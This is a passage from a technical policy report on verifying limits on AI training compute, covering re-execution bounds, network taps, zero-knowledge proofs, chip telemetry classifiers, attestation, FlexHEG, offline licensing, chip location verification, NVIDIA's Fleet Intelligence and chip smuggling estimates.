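| Declared work re-run | Learned, but with an assumed difference between cards and a known clock speed | 0.34 | 3 years |
| Hidden work resembles the measured transformer blocks | Assumed | 0.071 | 14 years |
| Idle state pinned down | Assumed | 0.059 | 17 years |

Kimpson and colleagues based the 0.05 pJ figure on the close agreement between their four A100s. They haven't measured the difference between other types of card, or between facilities with different cooling. If the figure were 0.2 pJ, β* would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

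The step to 0.071 is the least well supported. The verifier assumes, without new evidence, that the hidden work belongs to the same class as the transformer layer, and so raises the minimum energy of a hidden operation to the 2.53 pJ measured for that layer. An operator who found useful work that took less energy per operation could hide more of it.

The last assumption is easier to defend. The lowest idle reading, 62.9 watts, came from a cold card. A card that is busy throughout the period has a program and data in its memory, and the lowest reading in that state was 73.4 watts. Excluding the cold card narrows the uncertainty about idle power from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. If the verifier makes this assumption but none about the hidden work, β* is 0.28, and the 10,000 cards would take about three and a half years to reach 10^26. A β* of 0.28 is probably a better guide than 0.059 to what re-execution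 offers.

With 100,000 A100s, even a bound of 0.059 would allow 10^26 hidden operations in less than two years.

### The missing clock speed

Every figure below 1.16 in the table depends on the verifier knowing the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, because voltage, and so energy per operation, usually changes with clock speed. The verifier's re-run measures the energy the work uses at the verifier's clock speed, which may differ from the operator's.

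Suppose the verifier re-runs the work at the highest voltage and measures 2.19 pJ. At the lowest voltage, the operator's card would have used about a third less, or 1.46 pJ, so the uncertainty is 0.73 pJ instead of 0.05. By a rough calculation, s is then 1.43 and β* is about 0.99. Kimpson and colleagues likewise conclude that the bound stays near 1 if the clock is unknown. The 10,000 cards could then reach 10^26 hidden operations in about a year, barely longer than if the verifier hadn't re-run anything.

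They see three possible ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the operator can't forge, the facility could lock its chips to an agreed speed, or an antenna beside the rack could detect it. None of these is ready for use. Until one is, re-execution mainly helps test whether declarations are true, and does little to lower the limit on how much work could be hidden.

### What travels between the chips

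A network tap copies some of the data passing through a cable, so it can show where data goes, which a power meter can't. In reinforcement learning, it could record generated text going to the training chips and updated weights coming back. It could also record chips combining their results after a training step, or several sites exchanging the weights of one model.

A tap would be most informative next to each chip, but Baker and colleagues consider this very difficult. Chips exchange terabytes a second with their memory and with neighbouring chips, often over proprietary connections or inside a sealed package. Connections between servers are easier to tap, but they still carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. A tap there would have to record random samples or process the data immediately.

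The verifier would then have to work out whether the samples are consistent with the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator also has to give the decryption keys to the computer that analyses it, though that computer can stay under the operator's supervision.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap at the boundary of the data centre instead. A gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a trusted facility, which re-runs the work. If the operator misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance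 of detecting at least one false record.

The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment transmits, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. The gateway rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information.

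The operator must route every outside connection through a gateway, let inspectors check the building for other channels, such as radio or signals sent along power lines, and keep all the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement requires. Its customers may also notice a slight delay.

In June 2026 the gateway existed only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite traffic at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months.

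A boundary tap is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden training out of the building, but it may not fully succeed. Because re-execution has to tolerate small differences in a model's answers, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage. The tap still doesn't detect hidden training that stays inside the building. A power meter inside would complement it, because the meter responds to computing whether or not the results leave.

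### Proofs instead of re-runs

Cryptography may eventually let an operator prove what it computed, with no need for a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a calculation gave a certain result without learning anything else about the secret inputs, such as the model's weights. Checking a proof can take less than a second, but producing one takes far more computing than the original calculation.

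Proving a full training run takes too long to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 80,000 steps would take more than two years, and leading language models have at least ten thousand times as many parameters.

Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving how well a finished model performs. The company commits to the weights before the auditor chooses a test text. The team measured the separate operations on an A100 and estimates from these measurements that a proof for 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proven score converts directly into perplexity, so a company could use such a proof to show that a particular model is within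 a limit of the kind OpenAI proposed. The proof would not show how the company trained the model, how much computing that took, or whether the company has a better model elsewhere.

Proofs of inference are closer to practical use but still require a lot of computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes FlashProve as the most efficient full system known, whose proving time per chip is roughly 71 to 93 times what an eight-chip server needs for prefill. Song's own system proves only a random sample of the calculation. In one test, it took 450 seconds of processing on a graphics card to prove a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. At the default settings, an operator could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that allowance to 10 per cent would make the proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

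Kimpson and colleagues also cite a study in which a "hollow" model, whose weights make the calculation trivial, passed proofs of inference with little computation. Even with a sound and efficient proof, a verifier would need another way to check for hidden work because, as Song explains, the proof shows that the operator has a valid record of the computation, not which chip carried it out.

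## Measurements and proofs made by the chip itself

An AI chip's own sensors and counters measure more than a meter on the supply cable can, but the operator controls the software that sends their readings to the verifier.

### What a chip's readings reveal

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a test of how well such readings show that a chip is training. They took nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the host (the computer that holds the card). They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA card, using at most eight cards per run. Of these, 867 were training runs, about half of them disguised, 352 were inference runs, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

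A random forest labelled each 30-second window as training or not, using changes over time as well as averages because a simple measure can mislead. For example, in a separate check on an H100, 101 of 286 inference configurations did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does.

The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time across all runs, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so at that rate a card never used for training would cause about 88 false alarms a day.

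Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on 20 families of disguise, each time without giving it examples of the family being tested. When a disguise spread training over several cards, the classifier detected it at least 99.6 per cent of the time. The hardest disguises to detect were those an operator might design after studying the previous version of the classifier. The new version detected 43 to 87 per cent of these, but only with examples of similar disguises to learn from. The previous version had no such examples, and its detection rate fell as low as 6 per cent. A treaty verifier could be in the same position if a rival state had inspected its detector.

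A cloud company could use a classifier like this to monitor its customers, because the company controls the software that delivers the readings. Under a treaty, the owner of the chips is the party being inspected and could send the verifier false readings.

### Making the readings trustworthy

Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold for such an owner only if the chip has a hardware-enabled mechanism, a tamper-resistant feature that reports or restricts how the chip is used. It has to provide three guarantees:

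- The monitoring program gets the readings by a protected path, so the operator can't change them on the way.
- The chip signs the readings before sending them, so nobody can substitute readings from a permitted job.
- The verifier can confirm that the monitoring program is the agreed one, not a version that labels everything as inference.

Secure boot would help protect the path the readings take. When a chip starts, it checks its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) for the manufacturer's digital signature and refuses to load firmware without one. Approved firmware can then collect the readings before any of the operator's software handles them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes rollback protection, which stops a chip from loading an older version of its firmware.

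Attestation would provide the other two guarantees. The chip holds a private key that never leaves it, and the verifier has the matching public key. The chip calculates a hash of the monitoring program, adds the readings, and signs both with that private key. The verifier can use the public key to confirm that the message came from that chip and that nobody has changed it. The verifier then compares the hash with that of the agreed program. Each request contains a new random number, which the chip must include in its signed reply, so the operator can't reuse an old reply.

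A signature doesn't show that the sensor was right. If someone has interfered with the sensor itself, the chip will sign a false reading.

The H100 already has some of these features. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the chip has a key that NVIDIA builds in at manufacture, secure boot, and a way to attest to its state. NVIDIA developed them for confidential computing, which lets customers run programs on someone else's machine in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where the owner can't read or alter them. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 75 per cent of organisations were adopting confidential computing, so chip makers have a commercial reason to keep improving it.

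### The record of confidential computing

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with physical access to a server could obtain the keys used for attestation. The attacker could then defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing for graphics cards and run AI workloads without its protection.

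Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protections. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA doesn't claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering either. This may be acceptable to a cloud customer who mainly worries about hostile software, but it is a bigger problem under a treaty, because the party with the most reason to cheat keeps the machines in its own building.

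Some attacks don't require physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists a series of flaws in SGX, an older Intel system, to warn that such protections are hard to get right. NVIDIA's system is also difficult for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study from IBM Research, describes it as proprietary and highly complex.

A verifier may not need perfect protection, however. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and an operator that had to tamper with each of them would probably leave traces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends aiming to detect tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than to build hardware that nobody can break. Seals, cameras and random inspections could provide much of the evidence. They would be less useful against a software flaw, which an operator could exploit on every chip without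 opening the cases.

### Tests that trust neither the card nor its host

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for evidence that doesn't depend on any of these protections. The verifier gives the card a task and measures how long the answer takes. If the card is busy with other work, the answer should be late. They tested four tasks:

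- searching for a number whose hash is below a set value
- calculating a long chain of squares, each of which depends on the one before
- multiplying large matrices, which uses the same circuits as most AI work
- hashing a large block of random data that the verifier has already placed in the card's memory

The verifier has to check the answers without repeating all the work. For matrices, Monfared and colleagues use a method called Freivalds' algorithm. If the card reports that A × B = C, the verifier chooses a random vector r of zeros and ones and checks whether

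A(Br) = Cr

A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing this check, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Each check only multiplies matrices by vectors, which is much less work than multiplying two matrices. For the experiment's matrices, which had 32,768 rows and columns, five checks take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the original multiplication.

On an H100, the matrix task took longer when the card was also running a language model, and larger models caused longer delays. For the memory task, the team placed 60 gigabytes of random data on the card and asked for a hash at unpredictable times. The answer took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of the card's. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit in the card's memory alongside the data, so some data spilled into the host's memory and the answer was late.

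The memory task would suit cards that the operator declares idle, because it leaves no room for a large model. It would be less practical on a card in service, where its data would take up most of the memory. The other three tasks run continuously, which uses more power and slows the declared work.

These tests work on existing cards and don't need the chip maker's help, though the operator has to let the tasks run. But a late answer shows only that something else is using the card. The experiments with competing work all used inference, not training. Monfared and colleagues can identify a card's model but not the individual card, so another card of the same model could have produced the answer. They give no error rates and present their results as indicators rather than proof of what a card did.

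### Signed records of work

A chip could also produce a signed record of the work itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes records that would show how much computing a chip did, whether the work was training, or details such as which data it used and whether a safety test took place.

Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, that are developing ways to record training. In EQTY Lab's system, keys in the processor and the graphics card sign a list of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data that the operator loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. Such a record could identify the model and the weights that a training run started from, which a power meter can't do.

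Operators can create these records on existing cards that support confidential computing, such as the H100, without new hardware. The main technical limit is scale. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the technology as better suited to checking single cards than frontier training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of cards. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation brings encryption to a whole rack, but a large run needs many racks.

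The chip maker has to vouch for the keys, and a rival state has to trust the chip maker. The operator has to turn the feature on and share either the logs or the result of an automatic check. The operator could also run other software that leaves no record, so a valid record shows what happened during one job but not what else the chip did that day.

### A second processor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that would be harder to bypass. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors the data and instructions passing between them. A sealed case encloses the chip and the processor. If someone tampers with the case, the device erases its signing keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

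Guarantee processors could show two things that a power meter can't. Processors on many chips could combine their records into a single statement, such as that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, without revealing the exact number or the model to the verifier. They could also show that no run on a particular set of chips had exceeded a threshold.

Besides reporting, the FlexHEG processor could block a run that breaks an agreed rule, for example by halting training until the model has passed a test. The parties would have to agree on who can change the rules, such as the chip's owner or a group of governments.

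Putting the guarantee processor inside the AI chip would give the best security, but only the chip maker could do this, and only for new chips. Petrie and Aarne see more promise in the network card, which handles data passing between servers. Companies other than the chip maker can make replacement cards, and Amazon already uses its own network cards with some NVIDIA systems. A replacement card would be easier to disconnect from the AI chip than a built-in processor, so it would also need a secure case.

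Each state would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the device. This fear has already caused a dispute over features that report a chip's location. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that any party can inspect it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that inspectors also scan randomly chosen processors to check that they match the design, or that each device contain processors from three manufacturers and act only when two agree. Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scanned chip with its design still needs research.

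The sealed case is another difficulty. In April 2025, only four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard that covers physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how well these devices would resist an attack by a state. An AI chip also gives off a lot of heat, which the case has to let out without giving an attacker a way in.

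Even a perfect FlexHEG couldn't reveal how someone intends to use a result. Searching a program for security flaws involves the same computation whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them.

### Licences and limits on connections

FlexHEG will take years to develop, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on two simpler mechanisms at the same time: offline licensing and limits on the connections between chips.

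Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator, and each licence expires after a set amount of computing. This would give the verifier a firm upper limit on computing. If the licences for an operator's chips add up to 5 × 10^25 operations, those chips can't have completed a training run of 10^26. The limit would cover inference too, so a company with many customers would need a large allowance, which it might be able to use for training.

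*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could add a basic version to existing chips within a year. The chips would need secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, all of which are fairly common. Physical attacks could still defeat it, but they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

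A stronger version would build the checks into the silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would disable part of it if the licence expired. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

The larger obstacle is political, because whoever issues the licences can withhold them to shut down another country's chips. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce this risk, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. The chip maker also has to sign the firmware, which gives its home government some influence over the scheme.

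O'Gara and colleagues describe two limits on connections that would restrict how many chips can work together. In a "fixed set", chips exchange data quickly within a group chosen in advance but slowly with any chip outside it. With an "adjustable cap", chips check one another's identities and connect only up to a set number, which a regulator can change. Either limit would give the verifier a maximum cluster size, which it can't work out from a facility's total power.

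One proposal would limit each chip's communication outside its group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The updates for a model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, come to 140 gigabytes, so sending them over one such connection would take more than two minutes, while a normal training step takes about a second. But training methods that exchange data less often are improving, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have used them to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an operator might need to compromise only a few devices to connect clusters that should be separate. Chips in large clusters often fail, so honest operators would need a secure way to add replacements to a fixed group.

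### How ready the designs are

The table shows the state of each approach in 2026. All the ratings except those for the timing and memory tests come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April. "Near-term" means a design needs engineering but no basic research. "Needs research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear plan for building it.

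| Approach | What it adds to a power meter | Works on existing chips? | Who has to cooperate | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the chip's readings | Memory use, clock speed and data traffic | Yes, but without full protection for the readings | Operator and chip maker | Usable with a cooperative cloud company; near-term against disguises |
| Timing and memory tests | A check for other work on a card | Yes | Operator | Laboratory tests on two types of card, with no error rates |
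| Signed workload records | The program, data and model | Yes, on cards with confidential computing | Operator and chip maker; the rival state has to trust both the keys and the hardware | Needs research for use in a treaty |
| FlexHEG | Operations per model, and automatic checks of rules | Possibly, with a new network card or an added device | Operator and the states involved; the chip maker for a built-in version | Needs research |
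| Offline licensing | A firm limit on total computing | Yes, if the chip has the right security features | Chip maker, operator and licence issuer | Near-term using existing features; needs research to resist a state |
| Limits on connections | The maximum size of a cluster | Only with outside equipment | Operator and makers of chips or network equipment | Near-term with outside equipment; speculative inside chips |

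These ratings probably changed little by December, because new chips take years to design and manufacture. In June, Rahman and Tajdari still described the hardware their classifier needs as an open challenge.

Chips already in use will delay any design that requires new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. The older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if work began in December 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for frontier development between 2030 and 2034. The wait would be longer if growth in computing power slowed, because older chips would then make up a larger share of it.

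### Checking the chip against a meter

An external meter could expose a false report long before such hardware is common. If a chip reports that it is nearly idle while its supply cable carries 600 watts, either the chip is faulty or someone has falsified its readings. Petrie and Aarne recommend comparing power with a chip's other reports because power is difficult to falsify without physical changes. One FlexHEG prototype already measures power in detail.

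Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 gaming card. They plugged the computer into a smart plug and compared 13,571 pairs of readings from the plug and the card, taken during 49 workloads. For ordinary work, the relationship was

power at the plug ≈ 0.97 × power reported by the card + 76 watts

The 76 watts is roughly what the rest of the computer used. If the card reported 200 watts, the plug should have read about 270. A reading of 400 would leave 130 watts unexplained, more than three times the typical error of 38 watts.

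The comparison also revealed some disguises that didn't involve false readings. During ordinary AI and scientific work, power measured at the plug was 68 to 80 watts higher than the card reported. With four types of disguise, the gap was 180 to 230 watts, because these disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder and the card's readings didn't include that extra power.

A typical error of 38 watts would still leave room for hidden computation. On an A100, 38 watts would be enough for about 75 trillion operations per second of the type that used the least energy in Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, or a quarter of the card's peak rate on 16-bit numbers. Averaging over a longer period would reduce random errors, but not a constant one. The problem is greater for a whole facility. If 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts, an uncertainty of 1 per cent equals the full power of 100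 cards.

A meter could also help find gaps in signed records. If a card draws high power for an hour but its records cover only 20 minutes of work, the operator has to explain the other 40. A meter on one card's cable could help with the tests that Monfared and colleagues propose. If the card's power didn't rise while it was supposedly multiplying matrices for the verifier, another card probably supplied the answer.

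Matching power readings don't confirm everything else in a chip's report. Altered firmware could name a different program that draws the same power, or report a false clock speed. The tighter limits on hidden computation depend on the clock speed figure.

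## Locating chips, and finding those no meter watches

A power meter measures only the equipment wired to it. An operator could give inspectors accurate readings from every declared hall and still train a forbidden model in an undeclared building. To rule this out, a verifier has to know how many chips exist and where they are.

Governments mostly don't know where AI chips end up, even chips they restrict. Export-control officials have no accurate and reliable way to find out, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The study compares several ways of checking a chip's location and rates those based on signal delay the most promising.

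### Distance from delay

The method uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known positions. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its private key, as in attestation. The server then measures how long the signed reply took to arrive. Since no signal travels faster than light, this time limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v(t − t₀) / 2

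Here d is the distance to the chip, v is the speed of the signal, t is the measured time, and t₀ is the shortest time the chip could take to sign the number. The formula divides by 2 because the signal travels there and back.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and the verifier assumes signing took no time, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. For a server in Singapore, that rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A radio link is faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum. That raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out both.

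Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the same chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of that city by the fibre calculation. It can't be in Singapore, though it could be across the strait in Sumatra.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one can also come from a nearby chip, because cables rarely run straight and busy networks delay traffic. Each reply sets an upper limit on the chip's distance, so the verifier can send many challenges and use the fastest reply. An operator who delays the replies only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look nearer, the operator would need something close to the server that can sign with the chip's key.

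Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the limit on how far away the chip could be. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that even under the best conditions such a system could hardly locate a chip more precisely than about 20 kilometres, equivalent to a round-trip delay of 0.2 milliseconds. The method can therefore show that a chip has left a country, but often not which of two data centres in the same region it is in.

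Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to reach chips inside data centres and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The article also reports IAPS's estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months.

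A demonstration on an H100 used servers rented from Google, so some of the infrastructure already exists. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a small team of software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks. This shows that the method is simple, but not that it would withstand a state trying to defeat it.

### What a location leaves open

A chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet can't reply. The operator may have moved it, sold it or kept it as a spare. Some honest operators also keep sensitive data centres off the internet. An agreement must therefore set how long a chip may go without replying before the operator has to produce it for inspection.

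A small number of silent chips may be tolerable. Suppose a register lists 100,000 A100s and 1 per cent are silent. If the operator secretly put those 1,000 chips in one cluster and ran them at half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would take about 20 years to reach 10^26 operations. If 20 per cent were silent, they would take about a year. The verifier should also check whether the same chips stay silent, because ordinary faults and repairs would affect different chips over time.

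The result also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracts the key, another device can answer for the chip while the chip runs elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip instead by its hardware fingerprint, which comes from tiny physical differences between chips of the same model. In small tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. But a register could contain millions of chips, so even a very low error rate would cause many mistaken matches, and the tests were too small to establish a rate that low.

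Knowing exactly where a chip is does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The replies to a landmark server would be the same in both cases.

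### Fleet Intelligence

The most widely used system for reporting the identity and location of AI chips is Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA (2026) released for general use in May. The operator installs a program on each server. The program, whose source code anyone can inspect, sends readings such as power, temperature and errors to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. The operator can then view its chips on a map or in groups.

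On NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also uses attestation to check, daily or on request, that each chip is genuine and has approved firmware. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, support the service but not its attestation. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its product description how the service checks location.

In December 2025, an NVIDIA official told reporters that a feature then in development would estimate a chip's position from delays in its communication with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), citing the technology site The Register, says that Fleet Intelligence collects the network delay along with its other readings and signs them all with the chip's certificate.

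How easily the operator can falsify this delay depends on where the system measures it. If NVIDIA's server times a signed reply, the operator can't make a chip look nearer without the chip's key. If a program on the operator's own machine measures the delay, the operator may be able to change the measurement before the chip signs it. The reports don't make clear which method the system uses.

Until November 2026, operators could mostly choose whether to use the system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported early that month that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. Enrolment was still voluntary elsewhere, and NVIDIA didn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

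On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the company as saying that customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. NVIDIA will also continue to check chips in person after delivery.

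The system covers more than 100,000 chips, but NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It also hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how the audits will verify a location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The requirement leaves out large developers with their own data centres and buyers who obtained chips illegally, the operators most likely to worry a treaty verifier.

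### The law in Washington

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted their products, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

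The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final version. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but they have passed one every year for half a century.

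The bill doesn't specify a technology. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says that companies could use periodic on-site audits for data centres not connected to the internet. If many choose audits, the law would produce information less often than a system of landmark servers would.

Location checks can't detect remote use, such as a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia instead of importing it. An export rule that took effect on 19 November deals with this. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies based in China, or in about twenty other places, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 750 H100s.

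TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The limit is therefore about 2,400 A100s. Running at half of peak speed, that many would take roughly eight and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than a frontier training run needs. It also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by renting a little at each site.

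To enforce the rule, officials need to know who rents the chips and who owns the companies that rent them. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate this themselves. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, so the purpose of the work matters too. Neither a signed location nor a power reading can show who the customer is or what the chips are used for. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies that host other firms' servers to find out which chips they house, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose.

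### The back-door objection

China's cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether location features could give the United States a back door into secure systems. NVIDIA denies this. In August 2025 it also rejected calls from some policymakers for remote off switches, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

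Timing a signed reply doesn't require a way to disable the chip or read its data. Nothing in the Chip Security Act may be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. But an operator has to trust that the software and firmware do only what the manufacturer says. Fleet Intelligence also sends much more than a location, including readings of power and utilisation that could show a foreign company, and perhaps its government, how busy a data centre is.

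A treaty could specify a much smaller program that only signs random numbers, and both sides could inspect its code. Each side could also run its own landmark servers. It would again be harder to trust the company that vouches for the keys. A Chinese verifier checking American data centres would have to believe that NVIDIA hadn't kept copies of the keys or issued extra ones, and an American verifier would face the same problem with chips from Huawei.

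American chip companies also object on commercial grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House committee to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer reports a related concern that foreign buyers might choose Chinese chips to avoid American surveillance. Such a switch would also weaken verification, because a location system run by American companies covers only the chips they make.

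### Counting chips from the factory

A few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 90 per cent of them in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. To estimate how many chips are missing, including those that don't respond to location checks, the verifier could start with the number that left the factory and subtract those it can account for.

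Factory records show who ordered the chips, but the buyer may have lied about its identity. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. That is more than 25 times the 80,000 A100s that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months, though Huawei's chips and A100s are not directly comparable.

Sales and customs records have similar gaps. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with papers that listed Malaysia and Singapore as their destinations, El Español reports. Records can still help investigators after someone finds the hardware. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Blackwell servers at a data centre in Shanghai, and that their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed it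 had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

Investigators can also look for patterns across many records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, used trade and ownership records to trace restricted chips to China through universities, shell companies and South-East Asian countries. It found $13.4 million worth of chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is only about 540 chips, so public records evidently capture a small part of the trade.

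Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips vary widely. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, which would have provided 10 per cent of the country's computing capacity for training. Higher estimates put the share at 40 per cent. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives a range from tens of thousands of chips to one million, depending on assumptions.

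The range is so wide partly because some reports count chips that leave the legal supply chain, while others count chips on sale in China. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* warns that some chips probably appear in both counts. Adding the counts would therefore overstate the total, but neither count is complete by itself.

Even the middle estimate of 140,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations in under two months if all the chips were as fast as an A100 and ran in one cluster. They also outnumber the chips that NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers.

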